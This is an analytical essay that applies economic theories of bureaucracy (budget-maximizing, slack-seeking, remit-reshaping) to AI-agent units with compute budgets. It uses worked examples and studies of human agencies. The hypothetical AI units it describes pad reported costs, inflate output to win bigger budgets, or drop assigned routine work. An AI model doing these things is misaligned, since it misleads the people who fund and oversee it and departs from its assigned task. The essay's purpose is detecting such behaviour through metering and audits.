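# Telling budget-maximizing, slack-seeking and remit-reshaping AI units apart by what they do with resources

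## Three models of what an office wants, and what changes when AI agents run it

The economics of bureaucracy studies offices that receive a grant and deliver work in return, such as a government department or a company's research laboratory. These offices know much better than their funders what the work costs. Since the late 1960s, economists and political scientists have developed three main models of how an office uses that advantage: it produces too much, it produces a sensible amount at an inflated cost, or it changes which work it does. The same three possibilities arise when organizations give budgets of computing power to groups of AI agents, as some now do. These agents are programs that use language models to plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

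Suppose a software company leaves product testing to such a group. The agents write and run the tests, report the bugs and divide the work among themselves. Their computing bill is $40,000 in the spring quarter and $80,000 in the summer quarter. The manager who pays has two invoices and the agents' own two reports, and cannot tell from them why the bill doubled.

Perhaps the group is testing twice as much. It has added checks for features that hardly anyone uses, and each check, though done at a fair cost, is worth less to the company than it cost. The manager should then cap the output and order fewer tests. Or perhaps the group runs the same tests as in spring but pays too much for them, because it sends trivial jobs to the most expensive model and has three agents redo what one has finished. A cap on output wouldn't remove that waste, so the manager needs to audit costs. A third possibility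 is that the agents have changed the work itself. They have dropped the dull job of reproducing customers' bug reports and spent the summer on a new testing framework that nobody ordered. An audit might find that they built the framework efficiently, so the manager has to set the list of tasks and hold the group to it.

A spending limit is the obvious shortcut, and companies use it. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Uber's own staff drove that spending, so the case is only a loose parallel, but it shows that a limit caps the bill whatever the cause. In the testing example, a group that overproduces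 would have to run fewer tests, which is what the manager needs. But a group with padded costs could keep the padding and cut the tests, and a group that prefers building frameworks could abandon the rest of the bug reports.

### The sponsor, the unit and the offer

An *AI-run unit* is a part of an organization in which AI agents do and direct most of the work, with a budget and an assigned task. The *sponsor* funds the unit and receives its output. The *budget* is everything the sponsor gives the unit, whether money, processor hours or tokens, which are the pieces of text that providers count to bill for a language model's use. The *minimum cost* is the least the unit could have spent to produce what it delivered, and *slack* is the budget minus the minimum cost. If the testing group could have run the summer's tests for as little as $50,000, its $80,000 budget included $30,000 of slack.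 The unit's *remit* is the set of tasks the sponsor assigns to it.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a deployment of some ten thousand research agents. Lead agents belong to labs, and each directs about a hundred others once a project has funding. A human "mayor" controls a pool of credit, denominated in dollars of compute, and issues calls for proposals, but does not tell lead agents what to work on. Each lead agent may respond with a method and a budget, or decline and explain why. A panel of three AI judges scores the proposals, the best receive grants, and unspent credit returns to the pool. Each funded proposal results in a report.

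The economists started from a similar exchange. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, describe it as one between two monopolists. The bureau sells only to its sponsor, the sponsor buys those services only from the bureau, and the sponsor pays a total budget for the output rather than a price per unit. Gill's (1995) survey of the field, *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, identifies two advantages for the bureau in the original model. The bureau knows how much the sponsor would be willing to pay and does not have to itemize its costs, so it can offer a single take-it-or-leave-it package.

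According to Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau constructs its offer by finding the largest output it can produce for just under what that output is worth to the legislature, and then exaggerating the cost of anything smaller. Our testing group might report that 2,000 tests cost $80,000 and that 1,000 would still cost $75,000. The manager values 2,000 tests at slightly more than $80,000 and 1,000 at $60,000, so she buys 2,000. If she had known that 1,000 tests cost only $35,000, she would have bought 1,000 and come out $25,000 ahead.

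Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, point out that in the simple model the legislature tells the bureau how much it values each level of output and lets the bureau choose, which no sensible buyer would do. In the fuller version, a legislative committee makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer instead of the bureau. They also show that a bureau forced to quote a cost per unit loses much of its power to extract the most the sponsor would pay. Competition between labs also weakens that power in Research City, where one small call drew close to a hundred proposals. A lab that pads its budget there risks losing to one that does not, provided the judges can spot the padding. The models therefore fit best where one unit is the only supplier of its service, as the testing group is.

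AI also slightly changes what the unit knows that its sponsor doesn't. *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* (Wyckoff, 1990) describes the bureau's advantage as knowing both what its inputs cost and how they turn into output. The sponsor of an AI-run unit can look up the cost of a million tokens on the provider's price list, but she still doesn't know how many tokens the job needed.

### Niskanen, Migué and Bélanger, Dunleavy

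William Niskanen, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, proposed the budget-maximizing model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). In the model, officials maximize their bureau's total budget, provided it covers the minimum cost of what they produce. He reasoned that nearly everything an official might care about (salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage) rises with the budget. The bureau justifies the money by expanding output past the point where the last unit is worth its cost. In his basic case it produces this output without waste, and "no cost-effectiveness analysis will reveal any wasted resources." His 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, developed this into a general theory and concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Where the sponsor's demand is very high, however, the budget exceeds what the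 output needs and even this bureau carries what he called "fat", so finding slack does not rule out his model. Here, a *budget-maximizing unit* is one that seeks the largest budget and expands its output to justify it.

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger answered in 1974 that this was too narrow. Money that goes into production cannot also pay for extra staff or comfort. As Wyckoff sets out their argument, an official can enjoy only slack, the revenue left over after the cost of production. The official has to trade a bigger budget against more slack, and can't push either so far that the sponsor closes the bureau. Wyckoff draws this trade-off as a single curve, with the pure budget-maximizer at one point and the pure slack-maximizer at another, so an office may also sit somewhere between them. A *slack-seeking unit* seeks the largest gap between its budget and its minimum cost.

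In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1985) criticized economists for being vague about what officials value and for treating every bureau as a hierarchical line agency. In his account, developed further in a 1991 book, a bigger budget mostly benefits junior staff, while senior staff do the work of winning it. Senior staff would rather have interesting work close to power, so they reshape the office. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, list the means Dunleavy had in mind, from internal reorganizations to handing "low-level troublesome work" to someone else. This would explain why senior officials sometimes go along with budget cuts, which is puzzling on Niskanen's view. A *reshaping unit* is one that seeks a preferred kind of work and sheds the rest, even if its budget shrinks.

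Dunleavy later argued that officials' behavior varies by agency. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), he describes some top officials who oversupply, for instance in defense, and others who create queues or cut budgets too far, for instance in welfare. AI-run units differ in their models, instructions and tasks, so there is no reason to expect them to behave more uniformly.

### From the ministry to the AI-run unit

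None of these writers had software in mind, and no published study appears to have tested the three models against one another on AI-run units. Applying them to such units is therefore an extrapolation, though most of it is easy. Tokens and processor hours replace money, and subagents, the agents that another agent starts and directs, replace staff. The task specification, the written instructions that define the job, replaces the legal remit. Dollery and Hamburger explain that Dunleavy separated the core budget, which a bureau spends on its own operations, from the program budget, which includes money it passes on to others. This distinction is also useful for AI-run units, because one that hands its dull tasks to another unit could cut its own token count while the organization's total bill goes up.

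In some respects, the sponsor of an AI-run unit can see far more than a minister. Software can record every language model call, tool use and subagent, with times and token counts. Records made by equipment or software outside the unit's control are *metered use*, which the unit cannot edit. The sponsor can also run the work again. Asaria and colleagues observe that the designer of an agent society can vary its proportion of risk-takers, while no funder of human science can rerun a decade with a different proportion. The manager of the testing group could restore the codebase as it was in the spring, keep the same model and *harness* (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop), and change only the budget.

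However, reruns of the same task can differ widely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a large study of token use in coding tasks, found that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. A single run that costs twice as much is therefore weak evidence of anything, and comparing two budgets takes many runs under each. Complete records also help only if someone reads them. In Research City, the institutions see only each project group's proposal and report, however much the group's agents did in between.

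A sponsor has less basis for inferring the motives of an AI-run unit than those of a human-run office. Niskanen argued that officials seek larger budgets because these bring salary and power, while Dunleavy argued that they prefer small elite offices for the status and pleasant work. Agents draw no salary, and many stop running when their task ends, so they have no career to protect. Designers can build something like a career, though. The lead agents in Research City persist and earn reputations from the success of their projects, and the judges may or may not see those reputations. Asaria and colleagues also repeat an older argument that acquiring resources is useful for almost any final goal, which would give an agent a reason to seek budget even without pay. But that argument is about goals in general and does not show what a particular unit is doing.

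The sponsor also can't determine the motive by inspecting the system. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey written for economists, the machine-learning methods behind today's agents routinely leave their goals opaque, so that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." A log contains the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote out, but that reasoning may omit some of the computation that led to the actions.

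Researchers who study human bureaucracy have disagreed over a version of this problem. Dunleavy worked almost entirely from budget figures and did not interview officials, whereas Marsh and colleagues thought it absurd not to ask them. Dunleavy's approach looks like the safer starting point for AI-run units. An observer can look for a *signature*, which is a pattern in the measurements that only one of the models predicts. A signature describes behavior and does not require the agents to want anything. If the company scores its testing group on the number of tests, the group may expand just as Niskanen's bureau does, even though no agent in it values a budget. The manager's remedy is a cap on output either way. The drawback of leaving motive out is that the pattern may not last. The same agents might behave quite differently next quarter if the scoring rule changes.

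### The honest unit and the careless unit

Two duller explanations can also double a bill, and any test of the three models has to exclude them.

The first is an honest unit with hard tasks. Perhaps the product became more complicated over the summer and each test now takes more work. The budget rose because the minimum cost rose, there is no slack, and the remit hasn't changed. The manager can't reliably tell this from how hard the tasks look. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, human ratings of a task's difficulty correlated only weakly with its token cost, so a task that looks easy can still be expensive. Capping, auditing or restricting such a unit would mostly damage its work.

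The other is a careless unit, which wastes compute with no aim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes how Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, ran up a $1,000 bill in a weekend of coding with an AI agent. His account automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out, and he noticed only when he checked his phone at dinner. Jenkins blamed the choice of model, conversations that drifted away from what he wanted, and often "the agent's own mistakes". He was steering the agent himself, so this was hardly an AI-run unit, but none of those causes depends on a human being present.

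Carelessness is the harder of the two to exclude, because a careless unit also has slack, meaning that its budget exceeds its minimum cost. How that slack responds to closer monitoring or cheaper methods might distinguish it from a slack-seeking unit. Gill describes a 1985 model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen in which a bureau chooses how far to deceive its sponsor by weighing the extra budget against the chance of detection and the penalty. Padding of that kind should shrink when the sponsor watches more closely, but there is no reason to expect an agent that loses its way in long conversations to do so less often under audit. Jenkins began sending simple jobs to cheaper models and used a tool that forces terse replies, which he estimated cut token use by 70%. A change like that should lower a careless unit's bill for the same output, while a slack-seeking unit should find another use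 for the savings.

Before any measurement, the honest and careless explanations are probably more likely than the others combined. In a survey that Lichtenberg cites, 68% of U.S. companies said that at least some of their AI initiatives had run over budget in the past year, and that figure can be explained without budget-seeking agents.

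## What each model predicts about output, cost and task mix

A small worked example shows how far the three models differ, and also some conditions under which they look the same. Suppose a company has one AI-run unit for software tasks and no other supplier. The value to the sponsor of q tasks a quarter, in dollars, is

V(q) = 100q − q²/2

The first task is worth nearly $100 to her, and each further task is worth about a dollar less than the one before. Beyond the hundredth, extra tasks make her worse off. Each task costs the unit at least $60. Miller and Moe use the same kind of value curve, which they took from Niskanen, but they let the cost per task rise with output. Here it stays flat to keep the arithmetic short.

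An efficient unit stops when the next task would be worth less than it costs. That happens at 40 tasks, which cost $2,400 and are worth $3,200, so the sponsor gains $800. Budget-maximizing and slack-seeking units both take that $800 from her, in different ways.

### Three units and one sponsor

With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the unit can charge up to V(q) for q tasks.

The average value of a task is 100 − q/2, which falls to $60 at 80 tasks. The budget-maximizing unit therefore offers 80 tasks for $4,800, the most it can do without a loss. It has no slack, because every dollar goes into a task done at minimum cost. But the last task is worth only about $20 to the sponsor. The 40 tasks beyond the efficient number cost $2,400 and are worth $1,600, which wipes out the $800 surplus she would have had at the efficient number.

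The gap between V(q) and cost is widest at 40 tasks, the efficient output, so the slack-seeking unit stops there. It asks for the full $3,200, reports a cost of $80 per task and keeps $800. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (1984) draws this solution from Migué and Bélanger's *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion* (1974), in which the bureau produces until marginal cost equals marginal value, then turns its profit into higher costs. The bureau has to do this because the sponsor would probably claim any surplus that showed up in the accounts.

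Friedman illustrates why an official might prefer a smaller budget. Abe controls $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. In an AI-run unit, however, slack has to take the form of compute.

It can do so by actually raising its costs or by reporting them dishonestly, a distinction Conybeare makes, and a meter would detect dishonest reporting more easily. If the agents do the 40 tasks for $2,400 and report $3,200, metered use shows the gap at once, assuming they spend the other $800 on something outside the assigned tasks. If they instead send every job to an oversized model and redo finished work, the meter also reads $3,200. The sponsor would then have to show that someone could do the same tasks for $2,400.

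The reshaping unit selects tasks by kind. Suppose 10 of the 40 tasks are design work and 30 are routine, and each costs $60 whoever does it. The unit keeps the design tasks and passes the routine ones to another unit. Its own spending falls from $2,400 to $600 and the other unit spends $1,800, so the company's total rises only by the cost of explaining the tasks to the other unit. A sponsor who looks only at total output and cost per task would see nothing wrong.

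### What happens when a task gets cheaper

If compute is the unit's only expense and its provider cuts prices by a sixth, the minimum cost falls from $60 to $50 and the efficient output rises from 40 tasks to 50.

The budget-maximizing unit goes from 80 tasks to 100 and asks for $5,000. Its cost per task falls by the full $10 because it uses the whole saving to justify a larger budget and keeps none as slack. The slack-seeking unit goes from 40 tasks to 50 and asks for $3,750. The 50 tasks actually cost $2,500, so its slack grows from $800 to $1,250, and its reported cost per task falls only from $80 to $75. With this value curve, the slack-seeker's reported cost is always halfway between $100 and the true cost, so it passes on half of any saving.

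Niskanen found that when costs fall, a bureau with a constant unit cost grows twice as fast as a competitive industry. Likewise, the budget-maximizing unit here adds 20 tasks when an efficient supplier would add 10.

After the price cut, the maximizer's budget rises by about 4% and the slack-seeker's by about 17%, so a manager who watched only spending would wrongly suspect the slack-seeker of empire-building. The maximizer's small increase is consistent with Niskanen's model, in which a bureau's budget grows quickly at first as its costs fall and then hardly at all.

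An increase in the sponsor's demand produces a different pattern. Suppose a product launch makes every task worth $10 more to her, while the true cost stays at $60. The budget-maximizing unit expands to 100 tasks for $6,000, still at $60 each. The slack-seeking unit does 50 tasks for $4,250, and its reported cost per task rises from $80 to $85 although the work is the same. An AI-run unit could raise its reported cost this way only if it had some idea of how much the sponsor needed the work, which it might well get from its instructions.

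Budget-maximizing and slack-seeking units both have a reason to look for cheaper methods. Niskanen expected new bureaus, and bureaus whose costs had just risen, to be very cost conscious, because lower costs let them produce more. A slack-seeking unit also gains from a cheaper method, provided the sponsor doesn't find out. Looking for savings is therefore not evidence against either model, and the sponsor needs to check how much of each saving the unit passes on to her as a lower price.

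### One invoice, four explanations

The predictions above assume that the true cost is known. The sponsor usually knows only what she received and what she paid, which makes the models much harder to tell apart. An invoice for 40 tasks totaling $3,200 fits the slack-seeking unit with a true cost of $60 per task. It also fits a budget-maximizing unit with a true cost of $80 per task, since 40 tasks is the most that such a unit could cover. An honest unit with a fixed order for 40 hard tasks at $80 each would send the same invoice, as would a careless unit that wastes $20 on every $60 task.

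Niskanen saw part of this problem. An analyst who studies the budgets and outputs of a bureau with slack may learn only the bureau's estimate of its sponsor's demand. In the example, the maximizer and the slack-seeker both charge exactly V(q), so an analyst with a long run of their invoices could work out the sponsor's valuation but not the units' costs.

A price cut of known size helps much more. Suppose compute is the only cost in the four cases and its price falls by a sixth.

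| Unit behind the invoice | True minimum cost before | Tasks after the cut | Bill after the cut | Billed per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack-seeking | $60 | 50 | $3,750 | $75 |
| Budget-maximizing | $80 | about 67 | about $4,440 | about $67 |
| Honest, with a fixed order | $80 | 40 | about $2,670 | about $67 |
| Careless, with a fixed order | $60 | 40 | about $2,670 | about $67 |

The slack-seeker now stands out by its price and the maximizer by its output. The honest and careless units still look identical, because the cost of waste falls at the same rate as the cost of useful work. To tell them apart, the sponsor needs an outside estimate of what the tasks should cost. Niskanen proposed this kind of comparison for government, comparing a bureau's output and costs with those of a private firm with a similar product or, where the bureau is the only producer, with its own figures from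 another period.

The price test fails when tasks cost very little. At a true cost of $40 per task, the budget-maximizing unit could afford to do 120 tasks, but it stops at 100 because further tasks would lower V and therefore the budget the sponsor will grant. It receives $5,000 and spends $4,000, which leaves $1,000 of slack without the unit seeking it. At the same cost, the slack-seeking unit does 60 tasks for $4,200 and keeps $1,800. Low costs can therefore leave even a budget-maximizing unit with the fat that Niskanen found under high demand.

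In a 1984 note that Wyckoff summarizes, Cullis and Jones assumed that bureaus maximize their budgets. A bureau normally does this by pricing at cost and producing as much as possible, which rules out waste. The exception is a bureau whose costs are so low that pricing at cost would push output past the point where the sponsor wants more. Such a bureau can carry slack. They expected this exception to disappear over time because of Baumol's disease, the tendency of public services to become more expensive relative to other goods, and concluded that modern bureaus should be efficient. If the cost of an AI-run unit's tasks instead falls over time, the same reasoning implies that budget-maximizing units should gradually come to carry slack.

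In that region, a further cost cut also reverses which unit expands. If the true cost falls again, from $40 to about $33, the slack-seeker expands from 60 tasks to about 67, while the maximizer stays at 100 tasks and $5,000 and absorbs the whole saving. An observer who expected the maximizer to grow would mistake each unit for the other.

The budget-maximizing and slack-seeking models also make the same prediction when the sponsor's need is fixed, whatever the price. If she wants exactly 40 tasks and will pay $3,200 for them, a budget-maximizing unit gains nothing by doing more. It takes the $3,200, does the 40 tasks and ends up with $800 of slack, just as a slack-seeker would. Many AI-run units probably have fixed task lists, such as a queue of bug reports. For them, the two models' predictions differ only if the unit can persuade the sponsor that she needs more. Niskanen did expect bureaus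 to put a lot of effort into this kind of promotion.

Where the sponsor's demand is open-ended, the value of the last task is a better guide than slack. The slack-seeking unit's last task is always worth its true cost, which is $60 in the original example and $40 in the cheap one. The maximizer's last task is worth $20 but costs $60 in the original example, and is worth nothing but costs $40 in the cheap one. A sponsor could check this by asking herself which of the finished tasks she would have paid for individually. That isn't easy, but it relies on her own judgment of the work and doesn't require the unit to be truthful about its motives.

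These predictions also depend on how the sponsor pays. Conybeare discusses a rule that the economist Thompson suggested in 1973, under which the sponsor pays a uniform price for whatever quantity the bureau offers, equal to what the last unit of output is worth to her. In the example, she would pay 100 − q dollars for each task. The budget-maximizing unit then does 40 tasks for $2,400, and no measurement of output or cost would distinguish it from an efficient unit. The slack-seeker cuts back to 20 tasks at $80 each and keeps $400. The prediction of overproduction therefore applies to units that can sell a whole package, and a budget-maximizing unit on a per-task contract may look efficient.

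### Mixtures of budget and slack

Wyckoff's trade-off between budget and slack has an exact form:

S = E − c·q(y − tE, u₀)

S is slack, E is the budget and c is the true cost of a task. The sponsor has an income y and pays a share t of the unit's budget, which leaves her y − tE for everything else. u₀ is how well off she would be without the unit. The function q(y − tE, u₀) is the smallest output that keeps her from closing the unit. Slack is therefore the budget minus the cost of producing that output.

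As the budget grows from zero, slack rises until an extra dollar of budget requires work that costs exactly one more dollar, and then it falls. A pure slack-maximizer stops at that peak. A pure budget-maximizer continues until the cost of its output equals its budget and S is zero. No unit that values either slack or budget would stop before the peak, because it could still get more of both.

In the worked example, slack peaks at $800 with a budget of $3,200 and falls to zero at $4,800. A unit that cares about both budget and slack might ask for $4,200, do 60 tasks and keep $600. Compared with the peak, it would gain $1,000 of budget by giving up $200 of slack, but getting another $600 of budget would mean giving up all its remaining slack. This is a reason to expect compromises rather than extremes, although it depends on how much the unit cares about each.

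A compromise is hard to recognize from outside because a clumsy budget-maximizer can produce the same figures. If it wastes $10 on every task, its effective cost is $70 per task, and the most it can cover is also 60 tasks for $4,200. Conybeare shows that waste raises a bureau's costs and so pulls its output back toward the efficient level, which counts against Miller and Moe's suggestion that evidence of waste in bureaus supports Niskanen. Evidence that an AI-run unit wastes compute is therefore not evidence that it also does too many tasks.

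Wyckoff also predicts that the ratio of slack to budget will rise with the sponsor's income. As income rises, the curve shifts outward and becomes steeper, so the office must give up more slack than before for the same increase in budget. His intuition is that the sponsor can accept a 10% increase in slack more easily than a 10% increase in the whole budget, because slack is only a small part of what the sponsor pays. He says it is much easier to raise the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by 10% than the Pentagon's budget.

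Rising costs could overturn this result. For it to hold, Wyckoff shows, the sponsor's income growth divided by the growth in the cost of the service must exceed the share of her income that goes to the agency. In the United States, national income had grown by about 3.1% a year and the relative cost of public services by at most 2.5%, which gives a ratio above one. Defense, the largest agency, had never taken more than 15% of national income since the Second World War. The condition held easily, and Wyckoff concluded that federal agencies should be close to the slack-maximizing point. Migué and Bélanger had reached the same conclusion with a simpler model, while Cullis and Jones had predicted efficient bureaus.

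Wyckoff notes that his argument assumes the official's preferences are homothetic, meaning that the balance he strikes between slack and budget depends on their relative price and stays the same as both grow. The result could fail if an official increasingly wanted budget as the office expanded. Wyckoff finds this unlikely because slack and budget are only means to salary, comfort and power. That reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI-run unit whose agents draw no salary. If a scoring rule gives extra credit for scale, the unit may seek budget more strongly as it grows.

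The other, more serious limit here is that the argument takes u₀ as fixed, so a richer sponsor must be no better off without the agency than a poorer one. Wyckoff thinks this is plausible for defense or justice, because the country might not have earned the extra income without them. The assumption fails for a city resident, who can move elsewhere and keep the income, and then the model gives no clear prediction. A company that could close its AI-run unit and keep its revenue is much more like the resident. In the worked example, extra income has no effect because the sponsor keeps it with or without the unit, so she accepts the same offers. Wyckoff's proof also assumes that the cost of the service rises over time, and it would need reworking for a unit whose tasks get cheaper. His curve is useful for AI-run units, but there is little support for the forecast that they will move toward slack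 as their sponsors get richer.

Monitoring may give a better reason to expect slack. Conybeare cites Breton and Wintrobe's argument that inefficiency should be more common than overproduction because sponsors find it harder to detect. The sponsor of an AI-run unit can count its tasks more easily than establish their minimum cost. If she rarely reruns tasks to check their cost, a unit that could either overproduce or build in slack would do better with slack.

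### Which work the unit keeps

According to Dollery and Hamburger, Dunleavy's senior officials wanted interesting work close to power, freedom from routine management, wide discretion and a small hierarchy. Suppose the unit in the example gains something from every design task it does itself and loses something from every routine one. It will then pass on all 30 routine tasks if it can, even though this saves the company nothing.

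The sponsor can detect reshaping in the accounts by applying Dunleavy's distinction between core and program budgets. The core budget is the unit's own use of compute. It should include the unit's subagents, because otherwise any lead agent that divided up its work would look like a reshaper. Work that the unit orders from another unit counts as passed on. Before the reshaping, the unit itself used all $2,400 of the compute, and afterwards it uses $600 and passes on the other $1,800. If the routine tasks go to human employees instead, the total compute bill falls by $1,800, but the work takes up staff hours in another department.

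The reshaping and budget-maximizing models differ most clearly in what they predict about control of the money. A budget-maximizing unit might willingly hand over the routine tasks as long as the $1,800 still passes through its accounts. It would resist if the sponsor proposed to pay the other unit directly, because its budget would shrink from $2,400 to $600. A reshaping unit would accept that arrangement and might even suggest it.

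The model also predicts how a unit responds to budget cuts. Marsh, Richards and Smith (2004), in *Understanding and Explaining Civil Service Reform*, read it as implying that an office protects its core budget while the program budget shrinks. If the sponsor cuts the reshaped unit's budget from $2,400 to $1,800, the unit should keep its 10 design tasks and pay for only 20 routine ones. An honest unit would drop the 10 tasks that matter least to the sponsor, whether design or routine.

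Otherwise this model's predictions are less specific than those of the other two. It doesn't specify total output, cost per task, or how much the unit responds to a fall in price. After the price cut in the example, the unit could do 12 design tasks with the money it used to spend on 10, or keep doing 10 and give up the savings, and either would fit the model. Dunleavy also expected some offices to maximize their budgets, mainly those that spend most of their money on themselves. An AI-run unit that does all its own work could therefore expand without contradicting him.

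The greater weakness is that the analyst has to say beforehand which work the unit prefers. Marsh and colleagues complained that Dunleavy assumed his list of preferences. Some of the senior civil servants they interviewed enjoyed management, and one denied that management and policy were separate activities. An analyst who picks the preferred category after seeing the records can make almost any shift in tasks look like reshaping. When Dollery and Hamburger considered changing the assumed preferences to fit their Australian data, they concluded that little would remain of the model. For an AI-run unit, the analyst should write down the preferred kind of work before opening the logs, perhaps based on what the scoring rule rewards.

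Honest delegation can also look like reshaping. If another unit can do routine tasks for $40 each, passing on all 30 saves the company $600, so an efficient unit would also pass them on. Only hand-offs that save the company nothing or raise its costs are evidence of reshaping, and the sponsor needs to know the receiving unit's costs as well to identify them.

Marsh and colleagues objected that the model's defenders relied on the uncheckable claim that officials would be doing more management if the reforms hadn't happened. With an AI-run unit, a sponsor can check the equivalent claim by rerunning the quarter with delegation switched off.

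### Predictions for all five units

The last comparison is how each unit responds when the sponsor gives it more money and asks for nothing in return. The theories don't quite cover this case because they assume the unit bargains for its budget, so these predictions extend them. Suppose the sponsor adds $600. The budget-maximizing unit should do 10 more tasks, even if they are worth less to her than they cost, because visible output supports its next budget request. The slack-seeking unit should do the same 40 tasks and report a cost of $95 for each. The reshaping unit should spend the money on more design work, and the honest unit should return it. A careless unit will spend the extra money only if its budget had been limiting its spending.

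The table is based on a true cost of $60 and a sponsor who accepts package offers. For the honest and careless units, it also uses a fixed order of 40 tasks. "True unit cost" is what the unit actually spends on a task.

| Measurement | Budget-maximizing | Slack-seeking | Reshaping | Honest | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 80 tasks, twice the efficient number | 40 tasks, the efficient number | About 40 in total, 10 of them by the unit itself | 40 tasks | 40 tasks, or fewer if the money runs out |
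| True unit cost | $60, the minimum | $60 if it pads only the report; up to $80 if it pads the work | About $60, plus the cost of handing tasks over | The minimum, which rises if tasks get harder | Above the minimum, and uneven between runs |
| Reported against metered cost | Equal | Report exceeds meter if it pads the report; equal if it pads the work | Equal for its own work; its meter misses the work it passed on | Equal | Roughly equal, with errors in either direction |
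| Unspent budget | None | None in the accounts | No clear prediction | Goes back to the sponsor | Unpredictable, with overruns |
| Price fall from $60 to $50 | 100 tasks for $5,000; the price per task falls by $10. Below $50, output and budget stop moving | 50 tasks for $3,750; the reported cost falls by $5 | Keeps the design tasks; no prediction for the total | Same order for a sixth less | Same order for about a sixth less, with the waste still in it |
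| Extra $600 | 10 more tasks | Same 40 tasks at $95 each | More design work | Returns it | More waste if money was the limit |
| Task mix | No preferred kind of task | No preferred kind of task | Moves toward design, even where handing over routine work saves nothing | As assigned; delegates where that is cheaper | May drift, in no consistent direction |

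## Studies of human agencies that tried to separate the models

Researchers who tested these models on government agencies could usually see what an agency spent and had some idea of what it delivered, but they didn't know what the work had to cost. Several ended up with evidence that fits two models equally well. A sponsor who used their methods on an AI-run unit would have the same problem unless she had better data.

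### How spending responds to costs

McGuire's *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) was the first direct test of Niskanen's model. The model implies that demand for public services will look elastic, meaning that a percentage fall in cost raises the quantity bought by a larger percentage, so total spending rises. It also restricts how an agency's demand for labor can respond to wages. McGuire compared both predictions with existing research on government activity and found support for neither.

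In the worked example, a fall in costs raised the budgets of both the budget-maximizing and the slack-seeking unit. If spending doesn't rise when costs fall, that is evidence against the take-it-or-leave-it offer that both models assume, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

The opposite result wouldn't have proved much either, because an efficient supplier in the example would also spend more after the price cut, $2,500 instead of $2,400. An analyst who studied only agencies with very low costs, where a budget-maximizer no longer expands, would find no response to cost and might wrongly reject Niskanen's model. McGuire's result is still a problem for the simple version of the model, in which the cost of the work is what limits the agency.

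### Efficiency scores

Another approach is to measure the slack. Duncombe, Miner and Ruggiero (1997) observed in *Empirical evaluation of bureaucratic models of inefficiency* that most researchers either measured inefficiency in public services or studied its causes, but not both. They used the measurement methods to test the bureaucratic models and found evidence for some of the models' implications.

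Their paper draws on data envelopment analysis, which compares each office with the best performers among its peers. Suppose several software units each do 40 similar tasks. The cheapest spends $3,000 and another spends $4,000, so the second scores 75%. But if the tasks could have been done for $2,400, the cheapest unit has $600 of slack and still scores 100%. If every unit pads its costs by the same amount, they all look efficient.

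Hayes, Razzolini and Ross (1998), in *Bureaucratic choice and nonoptimal provision of public goods*, assumed that officials maximize slack, as in Migué and Bélanger's account. They also assumed that the same services may achieve more in one community than in another, depending on who lives there. They then estimated efficiency scores for municipalities in Illinois, based on how much more each could have produced with its budget. Slack was higher in richer communities, in those with lower education levels, and where municipalities didn't have to compete for residents.

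The income result matches Wyckoff's prediction about richer sponsors, but that prediction doesn't cover city residents, who can move away. The competition result is easier to explain, because people who can leave for a better-run town limit what their officials can keep.

A low efficiency score can have several causes. Officials may have padded their costs, or they may have been careless because nobody was checking. Rich towns may also have bought better services than the scores measured, in which case some of the apparent slack was quality. The scores also don't detect overproduction, so an agency that produces twice as much as anyone wants, at minimum cost, gets a perfect score. Efficiency scores for AI-run units would have the same gap, and a sponsor who used them to look for budget-maximizing units would miss every unit that fit Niskanen's basic case.

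### Extra money for Swedish municipalities

Efficiency scores also don't establish cause and effect, because rich towns differ from poor ones in many ways besides money. Dahlberg, an economist at Uppsala University, estimated the effect of extra money by using a discontinuity in the Swedish grant system, a point at which the rules treat otherwise similar municipalities differently. Grants had a large effect on the number of bureaucrats in the central administration and none on the number of staff in child care, schools or elderly care. Dahlberg took this as support for the view that bureaucrats steer grants toward their own goals.

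This resembles giving the unit in the worked example an extra $600. A budget-maximizing municipality should have used the money to expand its services, and on this evidence the service workforce didn't grow. The result fits slack-seeking better if the new administrators mainly made life easier for the old ones, and it also fits reshaping if they did policy work that senior officials enjoyed. The central offices may also have been short of staff, in which case an honest municipality would have hired the same people. Staff numbers can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show what the new administrators did. The sponsor of an AI-run unit could find out what the extra money was used for by reading the logs of any subagents the unit started with it.

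### A budget game for transit managers

James Walker thought that budget records would never reveal what officials wanted and that direct questions would encourage them to lie. *Developing a test of economic theories of bureaucracy* (Walker 1995) therefore combined indirect questions with a budget game. In August 1994, staff of the Port Authority of Allegheny County, which runs buses and light rail around Pittsburgh, responded to 41 statements about their work, their agency and its spending. They then reallocated the agency's real budget among six divisions, first with the current total, then with 20% more, then with 20% less. Of the 51 people selected, 48 took part, and a programming bug left usable data from 43.

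Walker worked out how three types of official would respond to each statement. The first two came from Niskanen and Dunleavy, and the third from the sociologist Marshall Meyer, whose administrators are cautious and want more rules, layers and auditing. For example, Niskanen's official should agree that public servants have too many rules to follow, and Meyer's should disagree.

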